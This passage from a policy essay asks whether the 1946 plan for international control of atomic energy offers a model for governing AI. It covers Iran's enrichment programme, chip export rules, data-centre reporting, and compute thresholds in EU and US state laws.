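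Wohlstetter would have let states run power reactors on low-enriched fuel, provided that nobody reprocessed the spent fuel. He classed separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium and the plants that make them as dangerous. He read the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as limited by the treaty's purpose, so it could not cover activities that inspectors could not safeguard in time. He thought states would lose little, because fresh uranium was cheaper than recycled plutonium.

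Many governments rejected this. They had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian technology, and the treaty promised that access "without discrimination". Some also doubted that they could rely on foreign fuel, especially after the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974. In 1977 the United States pressed Japan, which imports nearly all its energy, to keep its new reprocessing plant at Tokai closed. Japan resisted and won permission to run it.

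Wohlstetter's economic argument has held up well, since reprocessing still costs more than mining uranium. The claim to equal treatment is harder to answer. Under the Board's plan, the United States would have handed over its own plants along with everyone else's, so the line between dangerous and safe work would have been the same for all countries. A ban on new enrichment plants, by contrast, lets the present owners keep theirs. Calculating warning time does not settle whether it is fair that Germany may enrich uranium and another country may not.

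Some states have accepted the restriction voluntarily. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing but kept the right to reopen the terms if a neighbour got a better deal. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply, but this does not change who may own an enrichment plant.

### Iran

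In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The construction alone would have violated the 1946 plan, but under the rules that then applied to Iran, the government did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA did find breaches, but they involved undeclared materials and experiments, not the plant's construction, and years of argument followed over what Iran intended.

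The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited both how far it could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could hold. Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. At that enrichment level, 300 kilograms of the gas contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium 235, a tenth of a significant quantity. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent. Few civilian uses require that level, but enriching to it did not in itself violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no ceiling on enrichment.

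Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, dated 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 percent, that is about 265 kilograms of uranium 235, or more than ten significant quantities. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), but Iran has not said what happened to the stock. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had been unable to account for it for 17 months, while the detection goal is one month.

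Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Declaring the plant was a step towards compliance, but under the 1946 plan it would have been an admission of a violation, because no nation was to run its own enrichment plant.

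A second war began on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports a ceasefire on 8 April, a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, and a 60-day period for nuclear talks that ended on 17 August without an agreement. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that giving his inspectors access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

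The United States and Iran still disagree sharply over enrichment itself. Washington demands zero enrichment, which amounts to banning the activity for one country. Iran's foreign ministry said on 15 November that it had no plan to suspend or reduce enrichment for a deal, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). With its known plants in ruins, Iran is for now mostly defending a right to enrich. Its security chief also insists the enriched uranium will stay in the country, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports.

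The dispute over the order of steps has also returned. Higashi (2026) writes in *An Iran-US deal is still possible* that the United States wants one comprehensive deal, including the return of inspectors and the disposal of the highly enriched uranium. Iran wants to proceed in phases, with relief from sanctions and the American naval blockade along the way. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the June memorandum was still available as a basis for talks.

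In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. The station depends on fuel from Russia, which has its own enrichment plants and has agreed to take the spent fuel back, so Iran can run it without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The spent fuel contains plutonium, so the reactor does not meet the 1946 plan's strict definition of safe, but it comes closer than anything else in the Iranian programme.

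## Whether AI has intrinsically dangerous steps

The Board wrote about atomic energy only and did not say what another technology would have to be like for the same method to work. But its reasons for drawing a line imply four conditions for a useful class of dangerous activities:

1. Nobody can cause the harm without the step.
2. People doing harmless work do not need to carry out the step themselves.
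3. Outsiders can see when someone carries it out.
4. Most of the benefits survive if states and companies give it up.

This list is a reconstruction and does not appear in the 1946 report, but each condition corresponds to something the Board relied on. Physics made uranium necessary. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be vastly harder if people could soon get atomic energy "from clay or iron or some other common material", but they saw no scientific evidence for this. They wanted arrangements that would hold for the next decade or two, and thought the field had enough "firm anchor points" to support them.

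A hospital could use tracers, and a power company could run a reactor, without owning an enrichment plant. The Authority would have kept these benefits available by leasing out fuel. Mines and production plants were large enough to notice, at least for someone who could enter the country.

Atomic energy did not meet these conditions perfectly. A gold mine with uranium in its ore has an innocent reason to exist, and the Soviet Union hid a whole weapons programme. So a fair test for AI is whether any step meets the conditions about as well as a uranium mine or an enrichment plant did.

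### One bomb, several dangers

The Board only had to prevent the making of bombs, so it could work backwards from the bomb to the three problems of making one. With AI, people worry about at least three outcomes. Someone might misuse a model, for example to design a pathogen or attack computer networks. Developers might lose control of a model that pursues aims they did not intend. Or one state might gain a decisive military advantage over the others. A line between dangerous and safe activities that suits one of these dangers may be in the wrong place for another.

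Misuse requires an existing model and a person who wants to do harm with it, so the natural place to draw the line between safe and dangerous activities is around the weights or access to the model. Loss of control could happen in the developer's data centre before any customer has used the model, so the line would have to come earlier, at the training run or the first internal use.

Among AI risks, loss of control best fits the 1946 idea of an activity that is dangerous whatever its operator intends, since even a well-meaning developer can lose control of a model. The 1946 remedy, international ownership, fits this risk less well because its main aim was to end rivalry between states. An international laboratory might face less pressure to hurry, but it could still lose control of a model.

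Military advantage from AI has no obvious starting point. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, which is why the Board could exempt much smaller amounts. In the AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude weapon changes its position in the world. The military value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with performance. They allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence might change this, but call the concept unproven. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can strike back after an attack, and they see no similar plateau for AI.

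*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, argues that every advance in civilian AI also increases military potential. If so, no advance is small enough to ignore, and a ban on activities that add military advantage would cover most of the industry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still uses nuclear arms control as its main model, partly because the stakes are comparable and partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. These are good reasons to choose a familiar example, but they do not identify an activity to prohibit.

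### Six steps compared with making bomb material

The table applies the four conditions to six steps in AI, with the production of fissionable material in 1946 as a benchmark. A "frontier" training run is one that produces a model among the most capable of its time.

| Step | Necessary to the harm? | Can harmless users leave it to others? | Can outsiders see it? | Would most benefits survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
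| Making fissionable material, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Usually, with access to the country | Yes, if the Authority supplied fuel |
| Making advanced chips | Yes, for frontier models | Yes, by buying chips | Yes | Yes, if the factories kept selling |
| Operating large data centres | Yes, for frontier training | Yes, by renting capacity | The building, but not the work inside | Only if the new owner kept renting out capacity |
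| Frontier training runs | Yes, for new abilities | Mostly | Only with information from inside | Present uses would; future ones depend on sharing |
| Possessing weights | For misuse, unless online access is enough | Mostly | No | Many, but nobody can recall released copies |
| Running a model | Yes | No | Only on a large scale | No |
| Research | Yes | No | Rarely | No |

**Chip manufacture** is a good candidate for international ownership. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts this concentration with the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Most countries and companies already buy their chips from someone else, so they would lose little if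 an international body owned the factories and served every customer.

Owning the chip factories would control how many chips exist, but someone would still have to monitor how buyers used them. Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would lease out fuel that had been denatured to make it hard to use in weapons. A chip that runs a hospital's software, however, can also help train a dangerous model. A manufacturer could sell only slower chips, but a buyer could partly compensate by using more of them.

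A chip factory is in some ways like a uranium mine, since it is far from the harm but hard for later stages to do without. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers a more exact comparison, in which a chip resembles a centrifuge, because it is where the processing happens, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. A chip factory then resembles a workshop that makes centrifuges. The Board listed enrichment plants as dangerous, but not the workshops that made their parts.

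**Large data centres** are easy to find because they need so much electricity. The same study gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each eight-chip machine draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 machines draw 25.5 megawatts, excluding cooling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* shows a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it, and notes that outsiders can detect and monitor both.

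An observer would learn less from a data centre than from a reactor. An operator may use the same chips to train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate of about 140 data centres larger than 100 megawatts in 2023. If one of them had been carrying out a forbidden training run, an observer who picked one of these sites at random would have had a 0.7 percent chance of choosing it.

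Inspectors could improve on that by examining the work itself. But according to the study, even a visit to count chips might reveal other secrets, and monitoring the computations is probably too intrusive between states with 2024 techniques. Zaidi and Dafoe find the same conflict in 1946. They doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as an existential threat.

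Frontier training runs are the best candidate for a class of intrinsically dangerous AI activity. A school, a hospital or a car maker can use an existing model, or train a small one, without carrying out a frontier run. The closest atomic parallel is a hospital that uses radioactive tracers but has no enrichment plant. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose depends on this difference, because it would halt dangerous advances but keep current applications.

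The comparison is weaker for what the step produces. Uranium enriched to 90 percent has few uses, so having it is a clue to the owner's plans. A very capable model has many uses, most of them harmless, and banning the training run would give up those that existing models cannot provide. An international body could train the model and share it, as the Authority would have shared its fuel, but the body would then have to decide what each user could do with the model.

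No one knows exactly how much compute is dangerous, either. Developers rely on "scaling laws", patterns measured in past training runs, which predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as compute rises. They predict particular abilities less reliably. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly, though researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from how they score the tests. A physicist in 1946 with access to the secret data could estimate how much plutonium a bomb needed, but nobody can yet calculate how much compute it takes to train a model that can design a pathogen or escape its developers' control, and the amount keeps changing as training methods improve.

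**Possession of weights** would be sensible to forbid if anyone could detect it, since many harmless users don't need their own copy and can send requests to a company that has one. But a copy fits on ordinary storage devices and gives off no radiation. Accounting doesn't help much either, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, whereas an owner of eight kilograms of plutonium can notice when one is stolen.

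The weapon material most like model weights is probably a culture of anthrax, which can also multiply from a tiny sample. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Bomb designs also spread easily, but they have often not been enough to produce a weapon. Weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the training run, which is the most expensive step. They are as portable as a blueprint and, for many purposes, as useful as the finished material. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) reaches a similar view and suggests that traditional treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads this way.

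People misuse AI by running models, but running models also produces nearly all of AI's benefits. In early 2024, one copy of a leading model needed perhaps a few dozen chips, far too few to notice from outside. Nvidia and Amazon had estimated that running models, or inference, made up 80 to 90 percent of their AI workload, so a rule against it would stop the industry's ordinary business to catch a few users. A rule against harmful purposes seems more suitable, as it did for chlorine. The exception might be very large deployments, such as thousands of copies working together, which need enough chips to be visible.

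AI research is harder to leave free than atomic research was in 1946. The Board could let universities study almost anything except explosives, because no paper would supply a state with the uranium it lacked. In AI, a better training method lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips, so free research gradually weakens a control on chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as one of the main limits of controlling AI through compute, along with untracked chips and domestic chip production.

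Governments may still be unable to restrict the research. In the 1970s the US government tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Some AI research needs large experiments, which are easier to find because they use many chips, but a researcher can also develop an idea on a whiteboard and email it abroad.

### Does AI have an equivalent of fissionable material?

Horowitz and Kahn say that AI has no intrinsically dangerous steps, and that the nuclear model is therefore wrong for it. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Chips are the closest candidate, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in time. They also think that open models slightly behind the best may be good enough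 for most commercial, criminal and military purposes, in which case a state could do a great deal of harm without the most advanced chips. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that everyone has.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) stress how widely AI has spread. Companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, and governments produced two. They also contrast AI with nuclear programmes, which they say divide sharply into civil and military. The same AI system might help a scientist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

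Klyman and Piliero overstate how clearly peaceful and military nuclear activities separate when they write that reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. Japan's reprocessing plant and the research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium had civilian uses. The Board knew about this overlap but could still define a class of dangerous activities, because harmless users could leave the dangerous steps to someone else. If AI has no such class, the overlap between civil and military uses is not enough to explain why.

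Their argument about copying is much stronger. They say that once a developer has openly released a model, very little can prevent it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. They conclude that governments should mostly limit behaviour. One of their precedents is the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by warships without limiting the ships themselves.

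### Testing the reply that chips are scarce and countable

Supporters of the analogy reply that chips are similar enough to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium, and compares the effect of compute on a model's abilities with the effect of fissile material on a bomb's yield. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons for controlling chips rather than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect large concentrations of them, owners can keep others from using them, anyone can measure their performance, and few companies can make them. Klyman and Piliero partly agree, accepting that governments can control who builds the most advanced models.

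Advanced chips are scarce because very few companies know how to make them, whereas uranium is necessary for a bomb because of the structure of atomic nuclei, which engineering can't change. When prospectors found more uranium than the Board had expected, there were more mines to watch, but a bomb still needed uranium or something made with its help. If several more countries learn to make advanced chips, an agreement among the present suppliers will no longer control the supply.

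Counting chips is also useful up to a point. If the world has 10 million advanced chips and an international register can account for 99 percent of them, the missing 1 percent is 100,000 chips, which could be enough for a frontier training run. Inspectors face the same problem with plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

But whoever has the missing chips must also power them. At the rate for the H100 machines, 100,000 chips draw about 127 megawatts before cooling, so a data centre of that size would be hard to hide. The register and the search for large power users would support each other, much as the Board expected of its controls on ore and its knowledge of the electricity industry. The search would fail if developers learned to train frontier models on chips scattered across many small sites.

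Chips also differ from reactor fuel because they are not used up, so the same chip can run a harmless job and then a dangerous one. A register of chips therefore shows an owner's capacity but not how the owner uses it. The number of chips matters less after training, because running a copy of the finished model takes so few.

The reply succeeds for the limited purpose of helping to control who can train frontier models. Chips are scarce and countable enough for this as long as few companies can make them and training stays concentrated in large data centres. Controlling chips does not similarly control who possesses a model or puts it to ordinary use. The analogy is therefore more useful for preventing loss of control during the development of a frontier model than for preventing misuse of one that is already on the internet.

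### Uses of an imperfect analogy

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that writers compare AI with nuclear technology in ways that do not require the two to be very similar. They borrow terms from nuclear strategy to describe rivalry between states, cite failures such as the Baruch Plan as warnings, and use governments' past discussions of international ownership to make other ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In a 2023 study that Hatz reviewed, Baker argues from the history of arms control that inspectors might be able to verify an AI agreement if they concentrated on hardware and developed their methods in advance.

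Her conclusion is persuasive, though her selection of works favours it. She included only works that drew on the nuclear field for insights about AI and made recommendations, so writers who had considered the comparison and abandoned it were less likely to appear. An analogy can also be a useful warning even if it doesn't show that AI has a step worth putting under a monopoly.

Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons from 1944 to 1951 are mostly political. They find that radical proposals can become official policy in a crisis, but that support may be brief and supporters may have quite different motives. Technical experts can shape a plan and still lose influence because opponents consider them naive. These lessons do not depend on whether AI chips resemble centrifuges. Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about generalizing from the period, since it is a single case and came just after a world war and two atomic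 bombings.

One difference they list is that nuclear technology in the 1940s existed in only a few places and had uncertain economic value, so there was little private industry for the international body proposed in 1946 to take over. AI is already a major economic technology, and private companies develop most of it. Even a step that met the other three conditions would now be much harder to take out of national and private hands. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by historians at RWTH Aachen, makes the related point that states adopted the nuclear control instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

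Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that the right governance model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that governments can monitor, an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may be suitable. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. If the risks are minimal, governance could resemble that of the internet.

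This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about AI as a whole, but Vermeer's categories can apply to the same model at different times. A frontier model takes a large data centre to create, which puts it near the nuclear case. If the developer or a thief then publishes the weights, the model becomes cheap to obtain and its makers can't take it back, so controls on chips and training runs have to work before the weights are published.

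## Sorting chips, data centres and training runs

Governments have begun to regulate the stages before a model's weights exist. American export rules cover chips and some data centres, while laws in the European Union and several American states cover training runs. These rules determine who must get an export licence, file a report or explain their safety precautions. None of them reserves an activity for an international body, as the 1946 plan would have done, or forbids a company to train a frontier model in its own country.

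### Which chips need a licence

The US Commerce Department rates a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

312 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for both. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting the slower figure.

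The department's rule of October 2023 set the main limit at a TPP of 4,800, just under the A100's. An exporter needs a licence to ship a chip above this limit to China and some other countries. The rule also covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine, if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. Nvidia's later H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, more than three times the main limit.

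Like the 20 percent limit on uranium enrichment, the TPP threshold of 4,800 is a point on a continuous scale. Using a chip with a TPP of 4,900 instead of 4,700 makes no particular difference to the model a developer builds. The threshold reflects which products the American government wanted to keep from China in 2022 and 2023.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the rules. The first version of the rules, from October 2022, applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia sold China a version of the A100 with slower links. A year later the department dropped that condition. Nvidia then offered the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began for a chip of its size. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100 could, which matters a great deal for running a model because the chip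 has to fetch the weights again and again as the model generates text. The H20 was therefore well suited to inference, but the limit on calculation did not cover it. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20 anyway, and a few months later it agreed to grant them.

In January 2026 the department went further and began reviewing applications to export chips to China case by case, if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and their memory speed was under a set limit. The technical threshold for requiring a licence had not changed, but the government had become more willing to approve exports of chips above it.

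In November 2026 the rules tightened again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as countries for which exporters now need a licence, because of the risk that buyers there pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt. The same chip may therefore go to an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but not to a Malaysian company's data centre there. The 1946 plan, by contrast, classed uranium mines as dangerous whichever state owned them.

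### Which data centres must report

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a general duty to declare large AI data centres. Companies had to report any cluster of machines that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, if the machines stood in a single data centre with fast links between them. That is about 100,000 H100 chips. Training typically runs at something like 40 percent of the hardware's top speed, so such a cluster could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in

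10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>20</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The line suited its purpose quite well, because finishing a run of that size within a month required a cluster that the government would know about. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California tried a different approach with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required operators of computing clusters to assess any customer who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, according to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. Later state laws left out this requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the current California and New York laws put obligations only on model developers.

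For environmental reasons, the European Union requires data centre owners to report energy and water figures once their computing equipment draws 500 kilowatts. Fewer than 400 H100 chips draw that much, so requiring owners to declare even fairly small data centres is practicable. A regulator can learn from the figures how much electricity a building uses, but not which models run there.

The American export rule of November 2026 contains a new line for data centres. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in third countries instead of importing them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement, presents the rule as a way to close that route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies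 with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100 chips, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

These chips would draw just under one megawatt before cooling, so nobody could identify such a site by its power lines. They would also be far too few for a frontier run, since at 40 percent of peak speed they would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The line therefore restricts much more than frontier training, including a good deal of fine-tuning and inference.

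The control also depends on who the customer is. A data centre operator can rent 50,000 chips to German companies without triggering it, but needs to consider it before renting 800 to a Chinese company. The exporter's duty also depends on what it knows, so an investigator has to establish what people in the company knew, which is the kind of inquiry the Board of 1946 wanted to avoid.

The same rule abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden rule containing that category. For now, American export law concentrates on hardware.

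### Which training runs trigger duties

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024. The table compares three of these laws.

| Law | Line | Main consequences above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
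| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model; larger companies must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million in compute costs | The developer must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

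New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

SB 53 also sorts developers by revenue. According to the National Law Review, its most demanding duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Even these duties leave companies a lot of freedom. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

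A developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter to make a prediction. It then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct the weights, which makes six.

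Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

This run is well above the European threshold and well below the Californian one, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations to California for this model.

Later work on the model can change that. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications toward the total. If the developer used another 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for reinforcement learning, the model would reach California's threshold. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning, as well as the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

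Outsiders can easily misapply the formula, because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Suppose the example model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 400 billion for each token. The correct answer is still 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but an outsider who used all 2 trillion would get 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> and conclude that the developer was breaking Californian law.

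Operations also vary in precision. Chips do at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The export rules correct for this by multiplying the rate by the bit length, but the training laws count every operation the same. One training run can therefore take at least twice as long as another of the same legal size on the same cluster.

### A fixed line and better methods

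Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP now will take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>*t*</sup>

after *t* years. Such estimates are uncertain, so the table also gives a slower and a faster rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
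|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

After a little over 15 months at the sixfold rate, a developer could match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model while staying under the European line. After two years, the 758 H100s could train such a model in about 108 days, compared with more than ten years now. Even at half that rate, California's line would stop covering today's frontier abilities almost at once, because a small gain in efficiency would let a developer match a model just above the line while staying below it.

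Dividing by six each year may exaggerate how fast small developers catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements work better in large runs. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. If this pattern holds, part of the measured progress would be available only to developers who can already afford large runs, and a compute line would hold for longer than the table suggests.

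As chips improve and investment grows, more companies can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Orrick expects could gradually bring more developers under the law. A legislature that wants to cover only the handful of leading companies will be tempted to raise that line, but one that wants to keep covering a particular dangerous ability has to lower it, by a factor of six each year according to an estimate by Ho and colleagues. California's legislators did not clearly choose between these aims. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

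That day may be closer than they expected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The pseudonymous backslashN, in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification on Twitter. If so, these models are below California's threshold even by its broad method of counting.

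SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company. A developer comes under the law once it has trained or started to train a single model above the compute threshold, and the forum user Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the disclosure does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model separately. In principle, a company could have to publish a report on an old model that took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not on a better one that took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Better training methods can therefore remove the duty to report on a new model, but not the duties that apply to the company as a whole.

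backslashN thought the news was very bad for international agreements that rely on watching large clusters, since unwatched ones might soon be big enough to matter. Nesov's answer was that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. By his guess, Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and methods developed since then might be about three times as efficient. A rival with those methods would still need 10<sup>26</sup> to match it. That is a fair reply about 2026, but it gives a watcher little comfort about 2028, when another two years of sixfold gains would reduce the 10<sup>26</sup> to less than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

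### Abilities that the count misses

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limiting "loss" instead of compute. Loss is the average error in a model's predictions during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Companies would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor their models better. One clear advantage over a compute limit is that a developer couldn't get around a loss limit by finding a method that reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute.

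Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks. Loss reflects only pretraining, and much of a model's ability now comes later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, a news report on his article, gives some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and Anthropic's index combines tests run under different conditions, so small gaps mean little, but o3's twelve-point lead despite its worse loss is harder to dismiss.

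This evidence is a stronger objection to a limit on loss than to SB 53, which counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. But it weakens the assumption behind any single compute threshold, that equal amounts of compute produce roughly equal abilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. If a unit of compute adds more ability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, developers will shift compute to reinforcement learning, and a threshold based on older models will be too high.

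No training law counts the compute that a user spends running the finished model. Each token takes about 2 × *N* operations, or 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> for the model with 400 billion parameters, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. If a user has the model attempt a hard problem 100 times and reason for a million tokens each time, the attempts take 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, 200,000 times as many as the short answer. The model may well then solve a problem that it otherwise could not. Yet the attempts use only about two millionths of the compute used in training, so adding them to the legal total would not move the model across the legal threshold.

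Copying is a larger gap. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. Suppose the stronger model took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the imitation has 30 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens. Its own training takes

6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP,

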